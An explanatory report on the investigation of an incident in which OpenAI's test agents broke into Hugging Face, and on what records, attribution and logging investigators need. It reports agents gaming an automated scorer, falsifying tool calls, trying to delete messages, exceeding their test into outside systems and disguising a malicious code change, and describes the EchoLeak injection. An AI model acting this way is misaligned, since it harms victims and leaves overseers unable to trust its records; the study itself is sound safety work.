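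Matching credentials are fairly weak evidence, because two attackers can steal or find the same ones, and some of those the agents had used were in a public dataset. But Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. All three matches together would be hard to explain as a coincidence. It is unclear from the published reports when Hugging Face first saw the server's name, and therefore whether the two companies could have made the connection sooner.

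### What each company reconstructed

OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source of the attack on 21 July and gave a short account of what it knew. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were demanding more detail and OpenAI had promised a technical report overseen by its board's safety committee. The next day Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

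Hugging Face published the first detailed report, a 23-page document, in late July. OpenAI had so far added only seven bullet points, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the company published a 37-page technical report on 26 August.

| Investigation | Main records | Period covered | Main publication |
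|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions by the attackers | 9 to 13 July | Late July |
| OpenAI | Its own systems' records, agents' transcripts and files from outside accounts | April to July | 26 August |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | Mostly 7 to 13 July | 26 August |

Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, an isolated computer for running programs. That probably explains why its list of actions starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the break-in. The list ends at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and Hugging Face estimated that the agents had been inside its systems for roughly two and a half days.

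OpenAI's table of events fits this estimate. It lists the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a little under two days and ten hours before the last action on Hugging Face's list. But OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

The OpenAI and METR reports also agree on the main times. Both put the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July and the first commands run on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July. They differ on when the message board started. OpenAI gives 16:01 UTC on 8 July, whereas METR puts the first message on the main board that evening and mentions that agents had used another board about five hours earlier. OpenAI and METR may have been timing different messages. METR did not see OpenAI's report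 before publication, and its job did not include checking the report's claims.

The reports by Hugging Face and OpenAI are useful for different things. Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems so other security teams could look for the same signs. OpenAI included no code and left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). But only OpenAI could explain where the agents had come from and which warnings it had missed.

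Early in its response, OpenAI also hired the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how they had affected others. OpenAI lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning it supported OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often arrange security investigations this way because it can help them keep the findings confidential if someone sues. Under a different arrangement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, would publish their own report.

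### Three people, six days and seven questions

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

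- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
- How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the last one. METR would not examine three other topics from its proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also would not judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes.

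OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for data. It also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Locking the model away after the attack was a sensible precaution, but it deprived METR of important evidence, because METR could not repeat the test with different instructions to see whether the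 agents would attack again.

### How the data grew

METR had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. It learned far more from the later visits, mostly because it had tested how much of the activity was missing from its data.

| Visit | Data from OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; a full copy of the message board late on the last day | METR could not draw confident conclusions |
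| 5 and 6 August | The same transcripts, with explanations of how OpenAI had chosen them | METR decoded shared files, estimated times and found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15 and 16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which it already had | METR traced the agents' joint projects and found falsified entries |

Each message an agent posted should appear both on the board and in that agent's transcript, so METR could run the test by picking messages at random and looking for the matching transcripts. In its first attempt, METR found 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack in its sample but could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that METR had transcripts for roughly 30% of the activity.

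After the second visit, OpenAI collected a much more complete set by searching for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. METR repeated its test with a random sample of 100 messages. It found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and identified the likely agent behind six more. If the transcripts had covered the agents behind only 95% of messages, a result this good would have occurred only about 4% of the time. METR therefore had good grounds to conclude that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

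The test could not detect an agent that had never used the main board. METR and OpenAI both found that agents had sometimes exchanged files elsewhere, including on outside services, although METR believes this was a small share of the total. Most transcripts were missing some of their agent's activity, partly because test environments had been reset. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the board's activity.

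The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that the agents had wanted test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that they had attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. It found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. OpenAI's August summary described the agents' attempts to get past the scorer, but still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

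METR's explanation relies largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not always be honest or complete. But the agents' actions also support that explanation, because they kept attacking after they had the answers.

### Missing times and altered records

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time stamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time stamps with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:10 at step 120, METR would put step 105 at 10:02:30. This assumes every step takes equally long, so one slow action can distort the estimates around it.

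METR tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. However, known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate.

OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions. METR had found times for ten of them, and these were correct to within seconds. It had estimated times for the other ten, which fell between actions with known times, and these estimates were correct to within a few minutes. Twenty actions is a small sample from more than a thousand transcripts, but the result suggests that METR's overall timeline is sound. An error of a few minutes would hardly affect an hourly chart of the attack, but it could easily reverse the order of two agents'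 actions.

METR also had to allow for records that the agents had altered. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately falsified. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. In every case METR found, the agent was only testing the technique on a small scale, and the result was easy to spot.

Even so, METR found the problem only on its third visit, because an earlier search for deception had missed it. The new search also missed some cases, so the true share is probably higher. METR could not rule out subtler changes, but thought it would probably have seen some attempts of medium difficulty if agents had managed any.

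The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the board. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but never saw one succeed. It had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy, so it could not check whether any agent succeeded then.

### AI agents as investigators

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts in six days, so METR gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI eventually raised the processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check.

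They made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents could also be too generous to the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack had proposed a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second analysis agent review the case, the second agent suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem.

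GPT-5.6 Sol posed a further risk because it had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) argued that the incident had tested the common idea that people could use AI to counter a rogue AI, and that the idea had proved inadequate.

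That conclusion is too broad. METR thought it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and Hugging Face had quickly reconstructed the attack on its systems with another developer's model. The stronger objection is to relying so heavily on one model that had been involved. Having a model from a different developer repeat part of the analysis would make a shared bias easier to spot, though it would not prevent ordinary mistakes.

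### A precedent, on OpenAI's terms

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI had the right to remove any other nonpublic information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, over three times as many as OpenAI let METR publish. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

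Critics objected that three people were far too few for an incident of this size and that the scope was much too narrow. Some did not think the investigation should be called independent. OpenAI chose the period, controlled the data and could edit the result, and METR would need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. OpenAI could also benefit from the publicity of an outside investigation without facing questions about its safeguards or response.

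METR described most of these limits but still called the investigation an "excellent precedent". It argued that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable, and noted that OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while still conducting its own investigation. Forlini quotes similar praise from METR on the day the report came out. METR had taken part in the arrangement it was judging, and it wants other companies to offer the same access.

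The way the data grew partly supports METR's case. On 3 August METR asked for a broader set of data but offered to proceed without it if the report described what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It changed course after METR's test showed that the selected transcripts contained only a minority of the activity. METR's right to publish the limits of its evidence may have encouraged OpenAI to supply more data.

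But the access widened only within the agreed scope. METR worked from OpenAI's records and did not combine them with Hugging Face's logs, so the inquiry was not a joint one. It also did not examine the days up to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's account is still the main public one for that part of the incident.

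## What would operators of AI agents have to record and share?

A joint inquiry into the July attack would have needed OpenAI's records, Hugging Face's logs, and the account records of the outside services that the agents had used, such as Modal.

### Who holds what

To decide which records an investigator needs, Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident:

- system factors, such as the way the developer trained the model or a fault in the scaffolding
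- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a false web page
- cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a poor decision or carries out an action badly (the term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind).

In the invented case of the retailer whose agent bought ten thousand umbrellas instead of one thousand, a recent change to the model would be a system factor, a garbled reply from the shipping service would be a contextual factor, and misreading a stock figure would be a cognitive error. The transcript might show the misreading, but only the developer knows what it changed in the model, and the shipping company would have to check what its service had sent.

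Ezell and colleagues address their advice to developers and deployers. Tool providers, hosts and victims hold some of the evidence too:

| Holder | Records | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Exact model version, list of recent changes, training documents, transcripts if the model ran on its servers | Whether the model had changed, and what it wrote before it acted |
| Deployer | Instructions, permissions, human approvals, scaffolding code and its logs | What the agent was supposed to do and what it was allowed to do |
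| Tool provider | Requests, replies, errors, tool version | Whether the tool did what the agent asked |
| Host (the company whose computers run the agent) | Account owner, running programs, network connections | Which customer's program made a connection |
| Victim | Logins, credentials used, network traffic, files opened or changed | What the agent did on the victim's systems |

The transcript can be in more than one place. If the retailer runs the scaffolding on its own machines, the developer sees only the text going into and out of the model, while the retailer can also record what the scaffolding did with that text. If the retailer has also downloaded the model and runs it itself, the developer has no transcript.

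Operators would have to record the exact model version because developers often update a model without changing its name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but together caused the problem. An outsider without a list of those changes would have had little idea what to investigate first.

Ezell and colleagues also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Suppose an earlier session had left nine thousand umbrellas in the shopping cart. The agent's transcript might show a correct order for one thousand more, and investigators would need the cart's history to explain the total of ten thousand.

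They want each incident report to identify the model version and the tools and to include a redacted log, but not all of this material. The developer and deployer would keep the complete log and show it to investigators if the case justified it.

Their example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the complete log matters. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could suggest causes of every kind from public information, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised this and complied anyway. The two failures might need different fixes, and investigators would need the model's reasoning to determine which had occurred.

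### Memory, delegation and messages

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026) extends the list for incidents in which someone attacks an agent. According to the paper, its description of an agent could also be useful when the agent itself causes the harm.

Operators would also need to record everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. An attacker could plant a false note in March that the agent first acts on in October. The October transcript would show the agent following the note but not where the note came from. If an agent can change its own memory, the operator should store the full contents, not just a version number.

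The paper also calls for the full chain of delegation, from the person or agent that first set the task to the agent that acted, and the identity used in each tool call. An agent may act with a user's permissions or with its own, and investigators need to know which. When several agents work together, operators should record their messages and which agents actually took part.

Operators should document what happened as well as what they intended. A company may have designed its purchasing agent to ask a manager before every order, but the manager may have switched on automatic approval months ago. Recording that the agent clicked "approve" is also more useful than recording where on the page it clicked, because the location means little once the page has changed.

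This list is preliminary and based on expert opinion. It does not specify which items should be compulsory or how long before and after an incident the logs must run. One of the items, documenting authentication tokens, is risky because a thief could use a stored copy of a working token to get into the system it protects.

### Whose agent was it?

The victim of an AI agent's actions may have excellent logs and still not know whom to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses Hugging Face as its example. The victim can see harmful actions, source accounts and network traffic, but these do not identify the model's developer, the particular run or the customer behind it. Human attackers are hard to identify for the same reason, but the problem is more urgent with agents because they can act very quickly across many systems, sometimes without anyone intending harm.

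An agent's name in a log is weak evidence of who was responsible for its actions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical intruder that identifies itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". The name would not show that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had told the intruder to break in, because a customer may have sent it and any program can give a false name. The paper adds that both makers and users of agents benefit if their agents are hard to trace, because they risk liability for what the agents do. Voluntary labelling may therefore be least common among the agents that investigators most need to trace.

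Several technical schemes go beyond a self-declared name:

- SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE checks what a program is and where it is running, then issues a short-lived digital certificate that other systems can verify. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists work on both by the computer company HPE among the contributions to a shared set of security tools for agents.
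- Cross App Access lets a company's login system control which applications an agent can connect to. The identity company Okta is building it into a restricted environment for agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.
- Web Bot Auth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force has been drafting, would let automated programs sign their requests to websites. A website could then check which organisation's key had signed a request.

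These schemes work best when the operator wants other companies to recognise its agents. They might not have exposed OpenAI's agents in July. Those agents had taken over a Modal customer's program, so a valid certificate on that program's traffic could have identified the customer rather than OpenAI.

If an agent has no identifier, investigators have to follow its traffic from one company's accounts to the next, or look for details that appear in two companies' records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually did.

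*Who Owns This Agent?* calls for a protocol that would let a victim ask the responsible developer to trace an interaction to the run that produced it. Agents would not have to reveal their operators all the time. Such a request could work like this:

1. The victim sends the main developers the times, network addresses and a short extract of the suspicious activity.
2. Each developer searches its own transcripts for matching tool calls.
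3. A developer that finds a match stops the run, preserves the records and tells the victim.
4. The developer identifies its customer only to an authorised investigator.

Hugging Face could have sent a request like this by 16 July, when it announced the break-in. That was three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. But developers would need proof that a request came from a real victim, or people could use the system to identify law-abiding users. The system would also fail for a downloaded model, because the model's developer would have no transcripts to search. Investigators would then have to start with the host's account records.

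*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions. It also recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve.

### The SAFE proposal

Some companies have already proposed their own rules. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, invited comments on a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other organisations wrote the draft. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 members that NVIDIA had launched eight days earlier.

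According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members of SAFE would have to report certain near misses and any incident in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An agent's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation might explain an incident, but its operator would still have to report it. That rule would cover tests like OpenAI's.

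Members would preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, logs, settings, credentials, records of human approvals and a complete timeline. They would also keep the versions of the model and its safeguards, and the identities of the programs involved. Campus Technology reports that reviewers would ask whether a cloud, testing, data or tool company had undermined a safeguard that others relied on.

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the deadlines:

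| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers if there is a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on fixes |

If the deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials, the confidential report would have been due on 24 July and the public one on 19 August. OpenAI published its technical report a week after the public deadline, although its short statement of 21 July might have counted as a preliminary report. The deadlines would not have led OpenAI to report the warnings it missed in June and early July, because a company cannot report a near miss that its staff have not recognised.

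SAFE would offer no legal protection to companies that report. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a short commentary, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A company that preserves a damaging transcript for SAFE could therefore have to give it to someone who is suing the company.

The drafters' model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which offers much more protection. People report to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their identities. The regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). But the waiver excludes accidents, so even a close copy of the system might not protect a company whose agents had done serious damage, though it would suit near misses better.

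Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA executive, told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does. The comparison is useful, but it mixes NASA's aviation reporting system, which collects written accounts, with accident investigation, in which investigators recover flight recorders.

The alliance expects companies to take part because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. Another NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. That is weak evidence, since NVIDIA helped write the proposal and supporting a draft is much easier than disclosing an embarrassing incident. GovAI recommends that governments pilot legal protection to encourage early and candid reports.

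Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance, although both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. If they stayed outside, SAFE might receive a victim's logs but not the transcripts needed to explain them. Both companies have a separate agreement with Google, Meta and others to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, found that the details of how companies use this agreement were unclear.

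The Linux Foundation took over the alliance on 2 September to give it neutral governance. SAFE was still a proposal that month, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments.

### Private data and trade secrets

Investigators need far more information than the public does, so an operator can keep a complete record and publish much less of it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests that standard reports should use fixed categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to include many cases. If only one bank in a small country uses a certain kind of agent, a report that names the country and the kind of agent would identify the bank.

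Publishing only totals or averages is safer but can still reveal what an individual victim lost. Suppose an exchange publishes the average loss in a category once it has five reports. A dishonest competitor files four false reports of $1 million each, and a real victim files the fifth. If the published average is $1.8 million, the total is $9 million, so the competitor can work out that the victim lost $5 million. The exchange therefore has to verify who is reporting before it publishes anything.

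Companies can also compare some secrets without revealing them. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is impractical to recover a long random password or token from its fingerprint. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had each sent fingerprints of the stolen tokens to a trusted third party, that party could have found the matches without seeing a working token. This would not be safe for short or common passwords, because someone could guess them and check whether the fingerprints matched. An operator could also use a hash to record which token an agent had used without storing the token itself.

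Reasoning text is harder to share because investigators have to read it. Ezell and colleagues recommend secure programmes that let investigators examine systems on the company's premises or through restricted connections. A reading room for transcripts would work similarly, letting investigators search everything but take away only what the agreed rules allowed. METR's visits to OpenAI came close to this arrangement.

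In a joint inquiry, no operator should control the room where the records are examined, because it could then decide which of its own records the others saw and might learn its competitors' secrets. Investigators would also need a capable AI model in the room to search the transcripts, preferably one whose developer was not involved in the incident, and enough computing power to run it. Ezell and colleagues warned in 2025 that no dedicated, secure system existed for sharing such records, and that regulators might lack the expertise to analyse them.

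### How long to keep records

Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose zero retention, meaning the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it.

A 30-day retention period can be too short. OpenAI staff noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, about eight weeks before the company connected its agents to the break-in. If OpenAI had deleted records of its internal tests after 30 days, the earliest records would have been gone by then. The EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that even this period may end before anyone notices an attack that builds up gradually.

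Storage costs are a weak argument against keeping text for longer. Suppose an inquiry needs 1,200 transcripts of five million tokens each. At about four bytes per token, they would take up 24 gigabytes, roughly as much as the investigators of the 2003 blackout collected. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost about 50 cents a month. A developer that processed ten trillion tokens a day would need 1,200 terabytes to keep 30 days of text, which would cost about $24,000 a month. Keeping six months of text would cost about $144,000 a month, still a small sum for a company of that size. Screenshots and copies of changed files could add much more, as could guarding and searching the records.

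Privacy is a better reason to limit retention. The longer operators keep records, the more there is for thieves to steal, and the longer they hold private conversations, nearly all of which have nothing to do with any incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that operators can extend when a case needs investigation. They would also allow longer periods for riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases from a user's account. They suggest strict rules on which customers can have zero retention. If such a customer's agent caused harm and the customer had kept no transcript either, investigators would have to rely on logs from tool providers, hosts and victims, which contain none of the agent's reasoning.

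### Records that agents could alter

OpenAI's agents falsified some of their tool calls and tried to delete messages from their shared board. The first precaution against such tampering is to have a separate program write the log where the agent cannot reach it.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 51, and a simple check finds the mismatch. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the operator also has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to another organisation, whose copies would not match the recalculated log.

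The outside organisation can hold these fingerprints without seeing any private data, but it cannot use them to restore a lost record. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt a server on 4 July. Outside fingerprints could have shown that records were missing, but only a full copy stored elsewhere would have saved the messages.

A second organisation could keep full, encrypted copies of the operator's records while the operator kept the key. The operator could not quietly delete the copies, and the second organisation could not read them. The operator might still lose the key or refuse to hand it over, so a third party could hold a spare for use under agreed conditions.

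*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends tamper-proof storage of everything in the model's context, since manipulated text may disappear after an attack. Doing this efficiently is still an open research problem. The Linux Foundation has taken on TRACE, a project that aims to provide verifiable evidence of what AI programs did while running.

Tamper-evident storage cannot show that an entry was true when the logging program wrote it. If an agent produced a false tool result and the program copied it exactly, every fingerprint would match. Investigators would have to compare the transcript with the tool provider's log. They can do that only if they can match the entries for each request, which is much easier if both companies recorded a shared identifier and accurate times.

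## How can the actions of agents at different companies be put in order?

Investigators can put entries from two companies' logs in order by comparing the recorded times, if the companies' clocks agreed closely enough. They can also follow cause and effect, because one company has to send a request before the other can receive it, whatever their clocks showed. In 2003, grid engineers aligned clocks by finding a disturbance that two recorders had captured. Investigators can align two companies' clocks in the same way, using a message that both companies logged.

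### Network clocks

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A computer sends a request to a time server and notes when the request left and when the reply arrived. The reply includes the times when the server received the request and sent the reply. The computer uses these four times to estimate how wrong its clock is, assuming that the request and the reply took equally long to travel.

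Ordinary computers that use NTP usually stay within a few milliseconds of the correct time, according to the online guide *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events*. Without NTP, their clocks drift by tens of parts per million. At 50 parts per million, a clock gains or loses 4.3 seconds a day. Clocks in a test environment with no internet access could drift like this unless the environment's owner provides a time server inside it.

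A precise time stamp isn't necessarily accurate. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools use, stores times in nanoseconds, but if the clock is three seconds off, so are the time stamps. And if a computer corrects its clock by setting it back two seconds, an action just after the correction gets an earlier time stamp than one just before it. Companies can guard against this by numbering their log entries and recording each clock correction.

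CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on logging in August 2026. Help Net Security's article *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* lists unreliable time stamps among the faults that can make a log useless in an incident, even when the system that produces it is fully connected.

### What a message proves

The classic account of ordering by cause and effect is Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. It defines "happened before" without using clocks:

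1. If two events occur in the same process, such as one running program, the earlier one in that process's own sequence happened before the later one.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If event X happened before Y, and Y happened before Z, then X happened before Z.

If these rules don't order two events, Lamport calls them concurrent. They may have occurred hours apart, but neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

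The same rules can also reveal how far apart two clocks were. In an invented example, company A's agent asks company B's agent to tidy a shared folder, and B's agent deletes a file before it replies. Meanwhile, A withdraws B's permission to delete files. All times are in seconds after noon:

| Event | Time on A's clock | Time on B's clock |
|---|---|---|
| A sends the request | 0.100 | |
| B receives the request | | 0.050 |
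| B deletes the file | | 0.120 |
| B sends its reply | | 0.200 |
| A withdraws permission | 0.250 | |
| A receives the reply | 0.400 | |

B seems to have received the request before A sent it, so B's clock must be behind. Call the difference *d*, and add it to B's times to convert them to A's clock. The two messages set limits on *d*:

- B received the request after A sent it, so 0.050 + *d* is more than 0.100, and *d* is more than 0.050.
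- B sent the reply before A received it, so 0.200 + *d* is less than 0.400, and *d* is less than 0.200.

B's clock was therefore between 0.050 and 0.200 seconds behind A's. B deleted the file at 0.120 by its own clock, which was between 0.170 and 0.320 by A's. A withdrew permission at 0.250, inside that range, so the investigators can't tell whether B's agent still had permission at the time of the deletion.

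The logs fit a deletion either just before or just after A withdrew permission. If the request and reply took equally long to arrive, as NTP assumes, *d* would be 0.125, the middle of the range, and the deletion would fall at 0.245, before the withdrawal. If the request took 0.100 seconds and the reply 0.050, *d* would be 0.150 and the deletion would fall at 0.270, after the withdrawal.

One more message could settle whether the deletion or the withdrawal came first. Suppose A sent another request at 0.500 and B logged its arrival at 0.350. Then *d* must be more than 0.150, so B deleted the file after 0.270 on A's clock, when it no longer had permission. If the deletion and the withdrawal had both passed through one server that numbered its entries, investigators could read the order from its log without comparing clocks.

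The range for *d* is as wide as the two messages' total travel time, here 0.150 seconds, so investigators should look for the fastest exchanges between two companies. They can narrow the range further by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit from many exchanges, as long as neither clock drifted much or was reset in between.

### Counters and phone calls

Lamport also showed how computers can order events consistently using counters. Each process adds one to its counter between events and attaches the current number to every message. When a process receives a number higher than its own, it raises its counter above that number. If A sends a message numbered 5 when B's counter is at 2, B might number the receipt 6. An effect then always has a higher number than its cause.

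The reverse doesn't hold, because an event numbered 6 may have nothing to do with one numbered 5 elsewhere. Lamport's method can put all the events in a single list, but the order of concurrent events is partly arbitrary. An inquiry that publishes a single numbered list of events has the same problem unless it marks the pairs whose order it doesn't know.

Unrecorded messages cause a different problem. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different one. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the call. Agents could likewise communicate through a file-sharing account or a message board that investigators don't know about. Their actions would then look unrelated even if one agent had told the other what to do. Well-synchronised clocks would at least show which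 agent acted first.

### Identifiers that travel with a request

To compare times this way, investigators have to match entries in B's log with entries in A's, which can be difficult if A sent B a thousand similar requests in an hour. A trace identifier that travels with each request solves this problem.

*Trace Context* (2021), published by W3C, which sets many of the web's technical standards, defines a common format for the identifiers that programs pass along with a request. The main line of text contains a version number, a 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character parent identifier and a flag indicating whether the sender may have recorded the request. Every program that handles part of the task keeps the trace identifier but replaces the parent identifier with one for its own operation.

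Suppose a retailer's agent asks a shipping firm for a delivery price, and the shipping firm asks a ferry company. With shortened identifiers, the records might look like this:

| Operation | Trace | Own identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent asks for a price | 7c1e | a1 | none |
| Shipping firm handles the request | 7c1e | b4 | a1 |
| Shipping firm asks the ferry company | 7c1e | c9 | b4 |
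| Ferry company handles the request | 7c1e | d2 | c9 |

Investigators can trace each operation to its parent, from the ferry company back to the retailer, and they know that each operation began after its parent. If the shipping firm had asked two ferry companies at once, the identifiers would not show which answered first, but the matched entries would include the sending and receiving times investigators need to compare the clocks.

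OpenTelemetry has adapted this kind of tracing to AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to an agent's identifier and version, the conversation it belongs to and the model it used. A log can list both the model the agent requested and the one that answered, which could reveal an update that the deployer had not noticed. But tools leave instructions and replies out of the record unless someone turns on that option, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026).

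Tracing agents' actions has been particularly difficult when they call tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. According to Greptime, the agent would produce one trace and the tool's server another, with nothing to connect them. An addition to the standard, now final, specifies where to put the W3C identifiers in an MCP message. According to Model Context Protocol, a shared convention is needed because traces would break if developers chose different names for the same field. The convention is included in the list of changes for the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

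W3C has recommended Trace Context since February 2020, but OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are less settled. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and were still marked "Development", with no official release, on 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Their names and structures could still change, so two companies that both follow the conventions might use different versions. Investigators could translate one version into the other, which is much easier than matching requests that have no identifier.

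### Where the trail breaks

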